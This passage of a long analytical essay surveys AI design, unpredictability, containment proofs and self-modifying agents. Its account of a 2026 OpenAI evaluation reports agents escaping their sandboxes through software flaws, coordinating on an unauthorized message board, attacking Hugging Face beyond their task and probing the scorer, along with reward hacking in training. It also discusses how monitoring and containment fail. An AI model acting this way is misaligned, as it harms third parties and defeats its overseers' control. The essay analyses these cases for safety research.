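OpenAI's researchers noticed that o3 often checked a fast program's answers by writing a second program that was slower but simpler. The model had learned to do some of the checking that people had programmed into o1-ioi. More training also helped, so the comparison is not a pure test of generality. But it shows that hand-written procedures can become unnecessary within months, much as Sutton would predict.

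Both comparisons involve models that companies have since replaced. They also involve tasks that are mostly text, where a general language model has a natural advantage.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows how well a narrow design can work. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a shape, and measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In a 2020 contest on proteins whose shapes were not yet public, AlphaFold 2 had a typical error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the backbone, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's error was 2.8 ångströms.

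John Jumper and colleagues, who described AlphaFold 2 in *Nature* in 2021, built a great deal of knowledge about proteins into the program. It compares a protein with related ones from other species, because parts of the chain that change together during evolution are often close together in the folded shape. Its network also has operations that help keep distances consistent, since the distances between any three points must form a possible triangle. With this help, training took about 11 days on 128 processor cores.

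No general language model of the time could do anything comparable. A narrow system was the right choice because the task was valuable enough to justify designing a system for it, and because data on known protein shapes already existed. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published in 2024, is somewhat more general. It also handles DNA, RNA and many small molecules, and its designers removed some of the specialized geometry. But it still predicts only molecular structures, and its designers had to choose that task for it.

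### A learning rule that a machine discovered

People wrote the learning rules for all these systems. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reduced that part of the design effort too, by having a machine search for a learning rule while many agents learned to play video games.

Each agent's network chooses moves and also produces extra numbers, called predictions, whose meaning the researchers did not specify. A second network, which serves as the learning rule, takes in the agent's moves, predictions and rewards over a stretch of play and sets targets for the first network's outputs. The agent adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to those targets. The researchers' program then adjusts the second network so that the agents earn more reward. After many rounds, the researchers freeze the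 second network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

They discovered one such rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. New agents using it averaged 13.86 on those games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. This average excludes the highest and lowest quarters of the results. Disco57 did better than every human-designed rule, including that of MuZero, AlphaZero's successor. It also beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games not used in the discovery. A rule discovered on a wider range of games did better on several other unfamiliar tests.

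The search took surprisingly little computation for such research. Oh and colleagues found the best version of Disco57 after about 600 million steps of play per game, which they say equals only three ordinary experiments on the 57 games. But people still had to decide what inputs the rule could use, how it could influence an agent and which games to use. The figure also leaves out the years of research through which they learned how to set up the search.

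The experiment weakens the constructivist argument that general learners are too complex for people to design, because people can design a search that finds the details of the learning rule. But it also supports the constructivist idea that machines should do more of their own design. Disco57 stays fixed while it trains an agent on a new game, so any redesign happens before the new task begins. If an agent needed a different rule partway through a task, someone would have to run the search again.

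## What designers can know about behaviour they did not foresee

The researchers who discovered Disco57 set up the search that produced it, but they had to run the search to find out what rule would emerge. A design can determine everything a program does without its designer knowing what that will be, even when the program is very small. One such program starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. From 26 it takes 10 steps and never goes above 40, while from 27 it takes 111 steps and climbs to 9,232. Nothing in the program is random, but its author would be unlikely to guess that there would be such a large difference. Nobody has proved that the program stops for every starting number.

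### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, thought machines could be dangerous when their designers cannot foresee what they will do. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. One of his examples was IBM's draughts program. It could use only the factors its programmer had listed, such as the value of the pieces, but it adjusted the weight of each factor by studying past games. After some hours of practice it could beat the programmer, often with tactics he had not foreseen.

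Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand anything a machine does, but he worried that they would understand it too late. A driver with good brakes can still hit a wall if he reacts too slowly. The owner of an automatic bottle factory might go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interrupt a machine in time, they had better be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want.

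Arthur Samuel, who wrote the draughts program and could be beaten by it, disagreed. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces part of his reply, which appeared in *Science* later in 1960. Samuel wrote that a machine has no will and that, except when it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He added that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from these by the programmer's rules. His view is close to Lovelace's objection.

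Samuel was right that the machine's behaviour comes from what was "put in", as long as that includes the games from which it learned. But Wiener was right that the programmer may not know what that behaviour will be. Samuel had to play against his program to find out how well it would play. By allowing for "subsidiary intentions", Samuel also concedes much of Wiener's point, because people often fail to foresee what follows from their own intentions. The owner of the bottle factory, for example, does not foresee that it will ruin him by following his instructions.

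In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later fears largely unjustified. That was a reasonable judgement of the previous twenty years, but Wiener had been warning about what would happen as machines improved. Samuel noted that Wiener had been much calmer in 1952, when he believed that computers would remain far simpler than brains. Samuel thought that nobody then could have foreseen how fast and complex computers would become.

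### Predicting the aim without the moves

Designers can sometimes predict the outcome of a machine's actions without being able to predict the actions themselves. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes this point about Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves. If they could have done so in their heads, they could have played as well as the machine. But they had good reason to expect that its moves would tend to lead to a win, and against a beginner they could have been nearly certain of one.

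Deep Blue's programmers knew its aim because they had written it into the program. Its search compared moves by how much they seemed to improve its chances of winning, and its results against strong players showed that it did this well. The rules of chess define winning exactly, so the aim in the program was the one the programmers wanted.

Outside such games, designers often have to use a measurable substitute for what they want. OpenAI recalls a well-known example in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An agent playing a boat-racing game learned to earn rewards by collecting the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. Its designers could have predicted that it would collect rewards, but they wrongly assumed that it would have to race to earn them.

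The aim of a trained network is even harder to know. Deep Blue's search used the definition of a win whenever it chose a move, whereas a network's training objective shapes its weights and usually is not used after that. If training rewards an agent when its programs pass tests, the agent may learn to write good programs, to get past the tests by any available means, or to do whatever other agents ask of it. These tendencies can produce the same behaviour throughout training and different behaviour only in an unfamiliar situation. Designers then have to infer the aim from what the agent does, which is much less reliable than reading it in the code.

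### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a limit on what designers can learn by having one program check another. If a property concerns only the outputs that programs give for their inputs, and some programs have it while others lack it, no checker can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

Rice's theorem follows from Turing's earlier proof that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. That proof works much like the one for the sequence that defeats every predictor. It uses a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of the result.

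The theorem applies only to behaviour. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) states it too broadly, for any non-trivial property of a Turing machine. A checker can count the characters in a program's code, for example. It can also run the program for a thousand steps on a given input to find out whether it stops by then.

Rice's theorem also does not rule out proofs about particular programs. Suppose we add an instruction to the halving and tripling program to stop after 1,000 steps. Anyone can then tell, without running it, that the program stops for every starting number.

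A proof can settle even hard cases. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss "busy beavers", the machines of a given size that write the most symbols before they stop. The best machine known with five internal states wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, but in 2016 it was still unknown whether about 40 others of that size would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining cases and had a computer check the proof. There is still no method that works for machines of every size.

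### Can anyone contain a superintelligent machine?

Alfonseca and colleagues' argument, which a journal published in 2021, concerns a machine far more intelligent than any person. They call such a machine containable if some control procedure stops it whenever it would harm people and lets it act otherwise. They argue that no such procedure is possible:

1. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program and every input, whether running the program would harm people.
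2. Take any program and put it inside a larger one. The larger program runs the original in isolation and then, if the original stops, does something harmful.
3. The larger program therefore does harm if, and only if, the original stops.
4. The checker could then tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

Since a superintelligent machine could run any program, they conclude that nobody could be sure of containing it.

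The proof works, but the definition of "containable" is very demanding, because the control procedure must never block a harmless action. A procedure that blocks everything would prevent all harm and fail only that part of the definition. A more useful one would let a program run only if somebody had proved it harmless. It would block some harmless programs but never let a harmful one through. Alfonseca and colleagues warn that isolating a superintelligent machine completely would mean giving up its benefits. Their theorem does not establish how much useful work a machine could do under a less drastic restriction, which is a practical question.

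Their argument also assumes that the machine can take at least one harmful action. If designers can remove that action, they don't need to predict when the machine would take it.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can prove some programs correct, for instance in train scheduling. But they say this works only for very restricted programs and inputs, and that a superintelligent machine would need a universal programming language and information about the whole world. Gabriel de Melo and colleagues replied in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025) that designers can build an unlimited number of systems from a finite set of operations they have proved safe, instead of starting with an arbitrary program. De Melo and colleagues would also require every system to stop after a finite number of steps.

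The reply is correct as a matter of logic. Programmers write sorting routines in universal programming languages and can still prove them correct. But parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together, so the proof has to cover the combination. Two heaters that have each been proven never to draw more than 2 kilowatts can still overload a circuit that can carry only 3. Designers also have to state precisely what they want to prove, which is easy for a limit on a heater's power and much harder for "does not harm people".

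### A bound that needs no prediction

A hot-water tank shows how designers can limit the results of behaviour that they cannot predict. Suppose a neural network controls the heater, and nobody understands how it decides. Each hour it requests some amount of heating, $u_t$, which could be any number at all. A simple device between the network and the heater clips this request, so that anything below zero becomes zero and anything above a maximum $H$ becomes $H$. If $h_t$ is the clipped value, measured in degrees of warming, and the tank loses a fraction $a$ of its excess over room temperature every hour, then

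$$T_{t+1}=T_t+a\,(T_{\text{room}}-T_t)+h_t,\qquad 0\le h_t\le H .$$

Suppose the room is at 20 °C, the tank loses a tenth of the temperature difference between it and the room each hour, and the heater can add at most 4 degrees an hour. At 60 °C, the tank loses 4 degrees an hour, which is the most the heater can replace. A tank that starts below 60 °C can therefore never get hotter than that. In general, the limit is $T_{\text{room}}+H/a$, where $H$ is the most the heater can add per hour and $a$ is the fraction of the difference lost per hour.

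The designer has not predicted any of the network's decisions. The limit would still hold if the network continued to learn, or even if it rewrote its own code, as long as it could not change the clipping device. But the limit depends on facts about the tank. If somebody insulates the tank so that it loses only a twentieth of the difference each hour, the limit rises to 100 °C and the water can boil, although the clipping device works as before. The limit also covers only the maximum temperature, so the network could still leave the water lukewarm, which lets dangerous bacteria grow.

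### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI relied on a similar kind of limit while testing how well its models could break into computer systems. Each agent, a running copy of a model, had to attack a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards in its products to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to contain the effects of anything the agents tried.

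OpenAI invited METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to investigate with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents found a way to communicate on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They got out through previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI had trusted to keep them isolated.

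The agents' weights were probably frozen throughout. OpenAI describes the July runs as evaluations, distinct from earlier training runs, and an evaluation normally measures a model without changing it. Training related to the main model may have continued separately, since OpenAI stopped it only on 25 July. The text available to the agents certainly changed during the attack, and it included more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. In the terms used earlier, this was a frozen model with memory and tools. It could behave in ways its designers had not foreseen without modifying itself, so freezing a system's weights is not enough to control it.

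The attack is weaker evidence that a fixed system can master a kind of task its designers did not foresee. OpenAI had asked the agents to break into software, and they did, but it had not foreseen that they would work together or choose a real company as their target.

Even the agents' purpose was hard to establish. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to obtain solutions to the test. METR found that their main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had discovered a general way to produce the hidden strings, but they believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not improve their scores. Someone who knew the agents' objective and exactly how the scorer worked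 would have expected them to submit the strings and stop. To predict the attack, that person would also have needed to know that the agents were mistaken about the check.

Some agents were not trying to pass their own tests. METR found that they volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail, because the results might help the other agents. Many recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, lists the agents' purpose and their willingness to make sacrifices for one another among five things she had been wrong about beforehand.

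The evidence that hundreds of agents cooperated is much firmer than any account of why they did, so METR's conclusions about motives deserve some caution. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. The agents they used made mistakes and ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

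OpenAI thinks that earlier training contributed to the behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test system, copied the original and received a reward. In another, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the website offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the computer to change the time, and this also earned a reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Agents also started to share information through unauthorized channels, and training reinforced this too. The learning rule strengthened whatever earned a reward, as its designers had written it to do.

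The attack also illustrates Wiener's point about speed. According to OpenAI, on 11 and 12 July the agents took less than 13 hours to get from their first foothold on a Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access in several parts of its systems. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July, and connected it with Hugging Face the next day.

But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes that OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to agents in the same kind of test, but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled a further security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Wiener had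 compared this sort of failure to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles may work but he cannot stand because he does not feel where his limbs are. OpenAI could have stopped the tests, and some of its staff had seen the behaviour, but the information did not reach the people who needed it.

Observation can also show how often a system misbehaves. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the standard instructions and software from its products could make agents more than a hundred times less likely to attack outside systems. This reduction is valuable, but unlike the limit on the tank's temperature, it does not rule out any behaviour. A hundredfold reduction applied evenly to the 700 attackers would still have left seven, and it took only one agent to set up the message board that the others joined.

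## Guarantees for systems that modify themselves

The limit on the water tank's temperature holds whatever happens to the network that controls the heater, because the network cannot change the clipping device. A system that can rewrite every part of itself has no part protected in this way. It may rewrite the code that checks its changes, or the goal it uses to judge them, and a guarantee its designers proved for the original program may then no longer apply.

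Designers cannot check every change beforehand because they do not know what the changes will be. In *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI* (2019), Creighton interviews Ramana Kumar, a safety researcher at DeepMind, who does not want to solve the problem by forbidding self-improvement. Allowing only harmless kinds, such as memory upgrades, would require people to understand self-improvement well enough to identify them, and he thinks anyone with that understanding could probably solve the whole problem. He would prefer people to delegate some of the work to an existing system, which would judge the safety of a successor too capable for people to assess. People would need good reasons to trust the existing system's judgement.

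A system that modifies itself has to reason about itself. AIXI never has to, because it stands outside its world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that a real agent is part of its world, and its model of that world has to fit inside the agent.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposes a system that changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how to write mathematical statements about themselves. The machine has a utility function, which measures success. A typical one is the total reward $r$ that the machine can expect from the present time $t$ until the end of its life at time $T$:

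$$u=E\Big[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T}r(\tau)\Big].$$

It also has a solver, which works on tasks by any ordinary learning method, and a searcher, which looks for improvements. The machine works as follows:

1. The solver and the searcher run side by side and share the machine's time.
2. The searcher starts from axioms, which are statements it may assume. They describe the hardware, the machine's original code, the utility function and whatever the designers know about the environment.
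3. The searcher proposes a rewrite and tries to prove that making it now would give higher utility than leaving the code as it is. Every line of the proof must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a rule of logic.
4. When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite at once. Until then, the search continues.

A rewrite may change any of the software, including the searcher. Rice's theorem does not prevent this, because the searcher has to find proofs for only some rewrites.

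Suppose a Gödel machine sorts parcels, gets one unit of reward for each, and has 100,000 seconds left to run. It takes 10 seconds per parcel. If it leaves its code alone, its searcher will find a 5-second routine after 20,000 seconds, so the machine will sort 2,000 parcels before the change and 16,000 after it, or 18,000 in total. Now the searcher proposes an 8-second routine. If the rewrite also deletes the searcher, the machine will sort only 12,500 parcels, so there is no proof that the rewrite is better. If the rewrite keeps the searcher, which still finds the 5-second routine after 20,000 seconds, the machine will sort 18,500. Schmidhuber calls the machine's rewrites globally optimal because "leaving the code as it is" includes every improvement that the old code would have found later.

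Schmidhuber notes in a later survey, *2006* (2007), that the machine may delete its searcher if it can prove that it will do better without one. From then on, the only safeguard is the proof it found beforehand, which is reliable only if the axioms are. If the designers omitted the fact that parcels tear at high speed, the machine might prove that a destructive routine is an improvement. A badly chosen utility function would be worse, because the machine would prove that each rewrite served the wrong goal.

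Gödel's work also implies that some useful rewrites have no proof. Schmidhuber is not worried, because he thinks humans could not do much about such cases either. But programmers constantly adopt improvements they have tested and never proved. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent self-editing system, also relies on tests.

Even when a proof exists, finding it may take far too long. Orseau told MIRI that Levin search can check a candidate program by running it, whereas a Gödel machine must search for a proof about each candidate. He very roughly compared this to going from exponential to double-exponential time. For example, $2^{20}$ is about a million, while $2^{2^{20}}$ has more than 300,000 digits. He also complained that Schmidhuber had not specified the machine precisely enough for anyone to say whether it works.

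To reduce the computation needed to find proofs, Schmidhuber has the searcher test short programs that write proofs instead of going through proofs one by one. It can therefore find a long proof quickly if the proof has a regular structure. It can also speed itself up once it has proved that a faster searcher would help. But the original searcher has to find that first proof, and nothing in the design ensures that this happens within the machine's lifetime. Orseau suggests a kind of proof that takes less computation, in which the machine simulates the effects of a rewrite for a limited number of steps. He adds that the result would start to look like an approximation of AIXI.

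Steunebrink was building a Gödel machine when he spoke to MIRI in 2013. He considered the problem of letting a program inspect and change itself at any moment solved, but he was still working on a description of the system that the system itself could reason about. Existing theorem provers usually assume that what they reason about does not change, but here it would include the running theorem prover. He also mentioned Löb's theorem, a result in logic, as a possible obstacle.

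### Why an agent cannot vouch for its own proofs

The parcel machine should choose the rewrite that keeps the searcher. To prove that this rewrite is better, it has to reason about what the searcher will do later. The searcher will make another change only after proving that the change is useful, but in general the machine cannot prove from this that the change will in fact be useful.

MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* uses a simpler agent to explain the difficulty. This agent takes an action only if it can prove that the result will be good. The agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule and has the same idea of "good". The successor will act only on proofs, but to infer from this that everything the successor does will be good, the agent must prove that whatever its own proof system proves is true.

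Let $T$ be a consistent proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and let $\Box\varphi$ mean "$T$ proves $\varphi$". Löb's theorem is

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi),\ \text{then } T \text{ proves } \varphi .$$

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's discovery that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose $T$ proves the statement "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true". If we add "$\varphi$ is false" to $T$ as an axiom, the enlarged system can prove that $T$ has no proof of $\varphi$, which amounts to proving that the enlarged system is consistent. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system is therefore inconsistent. This means "$\varphi$ is false" contradicts $T$, so $T$ proves $\varphi$.

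Therefore, $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves this statement, then it is true" only for statements it already proves. If it could do so for every statement, it would also prove that 0 = 1. The agent can act on a proof it already has, but it has difficulty relying on proofs that its successor has not yet found. If it could check all of those in advance, it would have little need for a successor.

In *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, a forum exchange about this work, someone suggests requiring a safety proof for every modification. The reply is that MIRI's researchers started from that rule. The obstacle is that an agent that follows the rule struggles to approve another agent that follows it.

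### Partial solutions

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that will approve successors very similar to themselves, including in their goals. It calls such agents "tiling" because the same pattern repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor.

A simple way around Löb's theorem is to give each successor a weaker proof system than its parent has. A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable, so an agent at level 100 can approve a successor at level 99, and so on. The levels run out after 100 generations. Each generation can also prove less than the one before, which is the opposite of what self-improvement is supposed to achieve.

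Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found more elaborate constructions. One uses an endless sequence of proof systems in which each can prove that the next is reliable, so the levels never run out. But an agent built this way may put off its goal forever. If the goal is for somebody to eventually press a button, each agent can leave the job to its successor, and the button is never pressed. Another construction leaves the level as an unspecified number, $\kappa$, so that parent and successor can run the same code, but the parent can still rely on the successor's proofs only at one level lower. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regarded these results as partial, and they had only a crude version for agents that reason with probabilities.

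### How certain must each rewrite be?

Fallenstein expects a real AI to use logic to prove things about its own code and probability for nearly everything else, including whether its actions will have good results in the world. Fallenstein wants proofs about the code because small risks add up. If a system rewrites itself a billion times, even a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting its goals each time would probably corrupt them. A chance of one in 100 billion would keep the total risk at about 1%. Fallenstein thinks only machine-checked proofs can provide such confidence, because nobody can test what a rewrite will do once the system is far more powerful.

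The risks add up like this only if the failures are largely independent. In the same interview, Luke Muehlhauser quotes the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who suggests looking for statistical methods that make a system's failures coincide. A billion rewrites that all succeed or fail together are about as risky as one. Fallenstein agrees that this would allow somewhat larger risks, but thinks most rewrites would still need extremely high confidence.

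Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped refine the tiling paper at a workshop, doubts that the problem is central. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he argues that talk of billions of rewrites is misleading. Ten improvements of 30% each make a system more than 13 times as efficient, and by then it can redo the earlier design work much better. If each of ten rewrites had a one-in-1,000 chance of failure, the total risk would be about 1%. Ordinary testing can sometimes provide that much confidence. Older versions of the system can also monitor newer ones, and engineers can save up small changes and check them together.

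Christiano also rejects the idea that an agent needs to prove its own reliability. People trust their own judgement because it has usually been right, and they treat a wise colleague's opinion as strong evidence, though new facts can overturn it. An agent could treat its successor's conclusions the same way. It would then estimate how good the successor's existence would be in the same way it estimates anything else. Christiano therefore expects researchers either to solve the problem on the way to human-level AI or to be able to leave it to an AI of that level.

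He is probably right that Löb's theorem is not the main obstacle, since a system that weighs evidence never has to prove that all its proofs are true. But his argument assumes an AI that already shares people's values and estimates consequences as well as they do, and a guarantee would be most useful when people are unsure whether an AI does either. He also expects that engineers can avoid errors that conceal themselves. The attack on Hugging Face is a reason for some caution about this, because OpenAI's staff saw signs of the agents' behaviour weeks beforehand and did not recognize how serious it was.

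A comment under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post announcing the tiling paper, defends the work but says it is "neither obvious nor certain" that solving the Löb problem would help anyone build safe AI. The comment argues that researchers have to start somewhere, and that a failed proof teaches more than a verbal argument.

### Trust without proof

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. They define an agent as trusting its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance, and they prove that some agents trust themselves in this sense.

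Their simplest agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, where a policy is a table with an action for every observation the agent might make. Some policies include actions that modify the agent, but for each of these, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without any modification. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

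The proof is correct but guarantees rather little. An agent with no preference about whether to modify itself might still do so. The table also leaves out the time the agent takes to think, although thinking faster is one of the most obvious reasons for an agent to rewrite its code. Demski and colleagues also object that an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later decision. They want a result that satisfies Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's "Vingean principle", which says that an agent should be able to trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict.

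Demski and colleagues therefore consider an agent that chooses one action at a time. Suppose somebody offers it a red and a green button, wipes its memory of the choice, and offers them again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If the agent expects its other self to press red, it will press red too, though it would earn more by committing to green in advance. To prove that such an agent trusts itself, they first assume that it never gets into situations like this. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and go on to look for weaker ones.

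LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* lists earlier attempts, including one with logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Part of the post about that attempt explains why it is hard. Using probabilities removes the Löbian obstacle, but researchers have not yet shown that a realistic agent would keep its safeguards.

### Rewrites that make learning impossible

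A system can keep its goals through every rewrite and still become worse at learning. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) examines when a self-modifying learner keeps the kind of statistical guarantee available for a fixed one.

Suppose a learner must label examples positive or negative. Its hypothesis class is the set of rules it can choose among. One measure of the class's capacity is its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. For instance, if the examples are numbers, rules of the form "everything above this threshold is positive" have VC dimension 1. They can label a single number either way, but they cannot label the lower of two numbers positive and the higher one negative.

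The guarantee is that, with enough examples, the learner will probably choose a rule whose error rate is within some small amount $\varepsilon$ of the best in the class. The same number of examples must be enough for every possible source of data. Wang and colleagues prove that this guarantee survives self-modification if and only if

$$\mathrm{VC}\Big(\bigcup_{H\text{ reachable}}H\Big)\le K\quad\text{for some finite }K .$$

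One must check that the union of all hypothesis classes the system could reach by rewriting itself has limited capacity.

If the capacity is limited, a standard theorem about fixed learners applies to the combined class. If it is unlimited, for any number of examples $m$ there are $2m$ points that the reachable rules can label in every possible way. Suppose a separate coin toss decides each point's label, and the $m$ examples are drawn from these points. The learner sees at most half the points and can only guess the labels of the others. On average it labels at least a quarter of all the points incorrectly, although some reachable rule labels them all correctly.

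Limiting each class separately is not enough. A system could move through classes that each contain only one rule, and so have VC dimension 0, and still be able to reach every possible rule. Treating the combined class as a single object resembles the interpreter argument, which treats a self-modifying program and its interpreter as one fixed program.

Wang and colleagues give the example of a learner that computes a polynomial from a number and labels the number by the sign of the result. A polynomial of degree $d$ can change sign $d$ times, so these rules have VC dimension $d+1$. The learner may raise the degree whenever this increases its utility, for instance by fitting its examples better. The number of examples it needs is roughly

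$$m\approx\frac{K+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of failure. The table gives the order of magnitude for $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants and the small logarithmic term.

| Highest degree | Capacity $K$ | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 999 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

A learner with 1,000 examples has about enough to learn a polynomial rule of degree 9. If it keeps raising the degree to remove its errors on those examples, it will have none left by degree 999, even if the labels are random. Each increase improves the fit, but the final rule may be useless for new examples.

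Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying system's capacity will grow without limit if its utility function includes a bonus for capacity and the system can always find a rewrite that adds capacity without worsening the fit. Few designers would want such a bonus. A system without one can also outgrow every limit if it may make such rewrites and nothing caps its capacity, but they do not prove that it will. Their results therefore do not show that self-modifying systems will usually ruin their own learning. A penalty on complexity can also protect learning without a fixed cap. Statisticians have long known that a learner can consider polynomials of every degree if it penalizes the higher ones and accepts them only when the better fit outweighs the penalty. With enough examples, it will do nearly as well as any given polynomial, but no single number of examples is enough for all of them.

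### Two gates

Wang and colleagues propose two tests, or gates, that a rewrite must pass. The first is a gain on validation data, which are examples kept apart from training:

$$\hat R_V(h_{\text{new}})\le\hat R_V(h_{\text{old}})-(2\varepsilon_V+\tau).$$

Here $\hat R_V$ is a rule's error rate on the validation data, $\varepsilon_V$ is the most that rate could plausibly differ from the true error rate, and $\tau$ is a margin set beforehand. The other gate caps capacity by requiring the new hypothesis class to lie within a larger class that the designers chose in advance and whose VC dimension is at most $K$.

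Suppose the old rule gets 20% of the validation examples wrong, $\varepsilon_V$ is 2 percentage points and $\tau$ is 1 point. The system then accepts a new rule only if it gets at most 15% wrong. The old rule's true error rate is at least 18% and the new one's is at most 17%, so the rewrite lowers the true error rate by at least one point. The system can reuse the same validation data for any number of rewrites, as long as nobody adjusts the cap or the margins after looking at the data.

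This assurance requires on the order of 25,000 validation examples to get $\varepsilon_V$ down to 2 points, even with a capacity of 10. The gates also limit how many times the system can change. If its true error rate starts at 20% and the best rule under the cap has an error rate of 5%, a one-point margin allows at most 15 rewrites.

A rewrite can also stop a system from learning without changing its capacity. Rules with a single threshold are easy to learn, but a system that cuts its permanent memory to eight bits can end up in only 256 states, so it can no longer learn thresholds that may be any whole number, even though the VC dimension is still 1. Switching to another learning rule does no harm as long as the system still finds the rule that best fits its examples, but no learning rule can restore the guarantee once capacity is unlimited.

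The system must also be unable to weaken the gates. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this creates a regress, since anything that protects the gates needs protection too if the system can change it. They suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or requiring every change to the gates to preserve the cap. They do not claim to have solved the problem, and their paper contains proofs but no experiments.

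### Do the bounds matter for large networks?

Modern neural networks often have far more capacity than this theory seems to allow. For a network with a capacity of one million trained on 50,000 examples, the formula gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 4.5, so it guarantees only that the network's error rate will be within 450 percentage points of the best possible. Every learner meets this guarantee, because error rates can't differ by more than 100 points. Yet such networks often work very well on new examples.

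Wang and colleagues reply that they do not predict that large networks will fail. A fixed network may do well because its training favours suitable rules and real data have a convenient structure. They are concerned that these conditions may not continue to hold for a system that keeps enlarging its own hypothesis class, and that no guarantee then covers every data source.

That is correct, but it makes the theorem much less useful in practice. If a network had no informative guarantee to begin with, self-modification cannot remove one. A cap on capacity low enough to provide a guarantee would be very restrictive, since 50,000 examples and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 allow a capacity of only about 500. Every real computer also already satisfies the theorem's condition. A system with one gigabyte of memory has at most $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ states, so its capacity is at most eight billion.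 That bound is finite, but the system would need around 800 billion examples to benefit from it.

The practical question is therefore how fast a system's flexibility grows compared with its evidence. VC dimension is probably the wrong measure of flexibility, because it covers every rule the system could use, however unlikely. Goldblum and colleagues got informative bounds for large networks by measuring how far they could compress the trained networks. A gate that limited the compressed size of each new rule might allow large networks and still stop a system from memorizing its tests. Requiring a real gain on protected validation data is useful in either case.

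### From learning to correction

In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) apply their result to safety. Methods such as training on human feedback assume that a system will keep learning from it. A self-modifying system might behave well today but change itself so that later corrections have little effect. They therefore want such systems to be "teachable", meaning still able to absorb new human information after any permitted series of rewrites.

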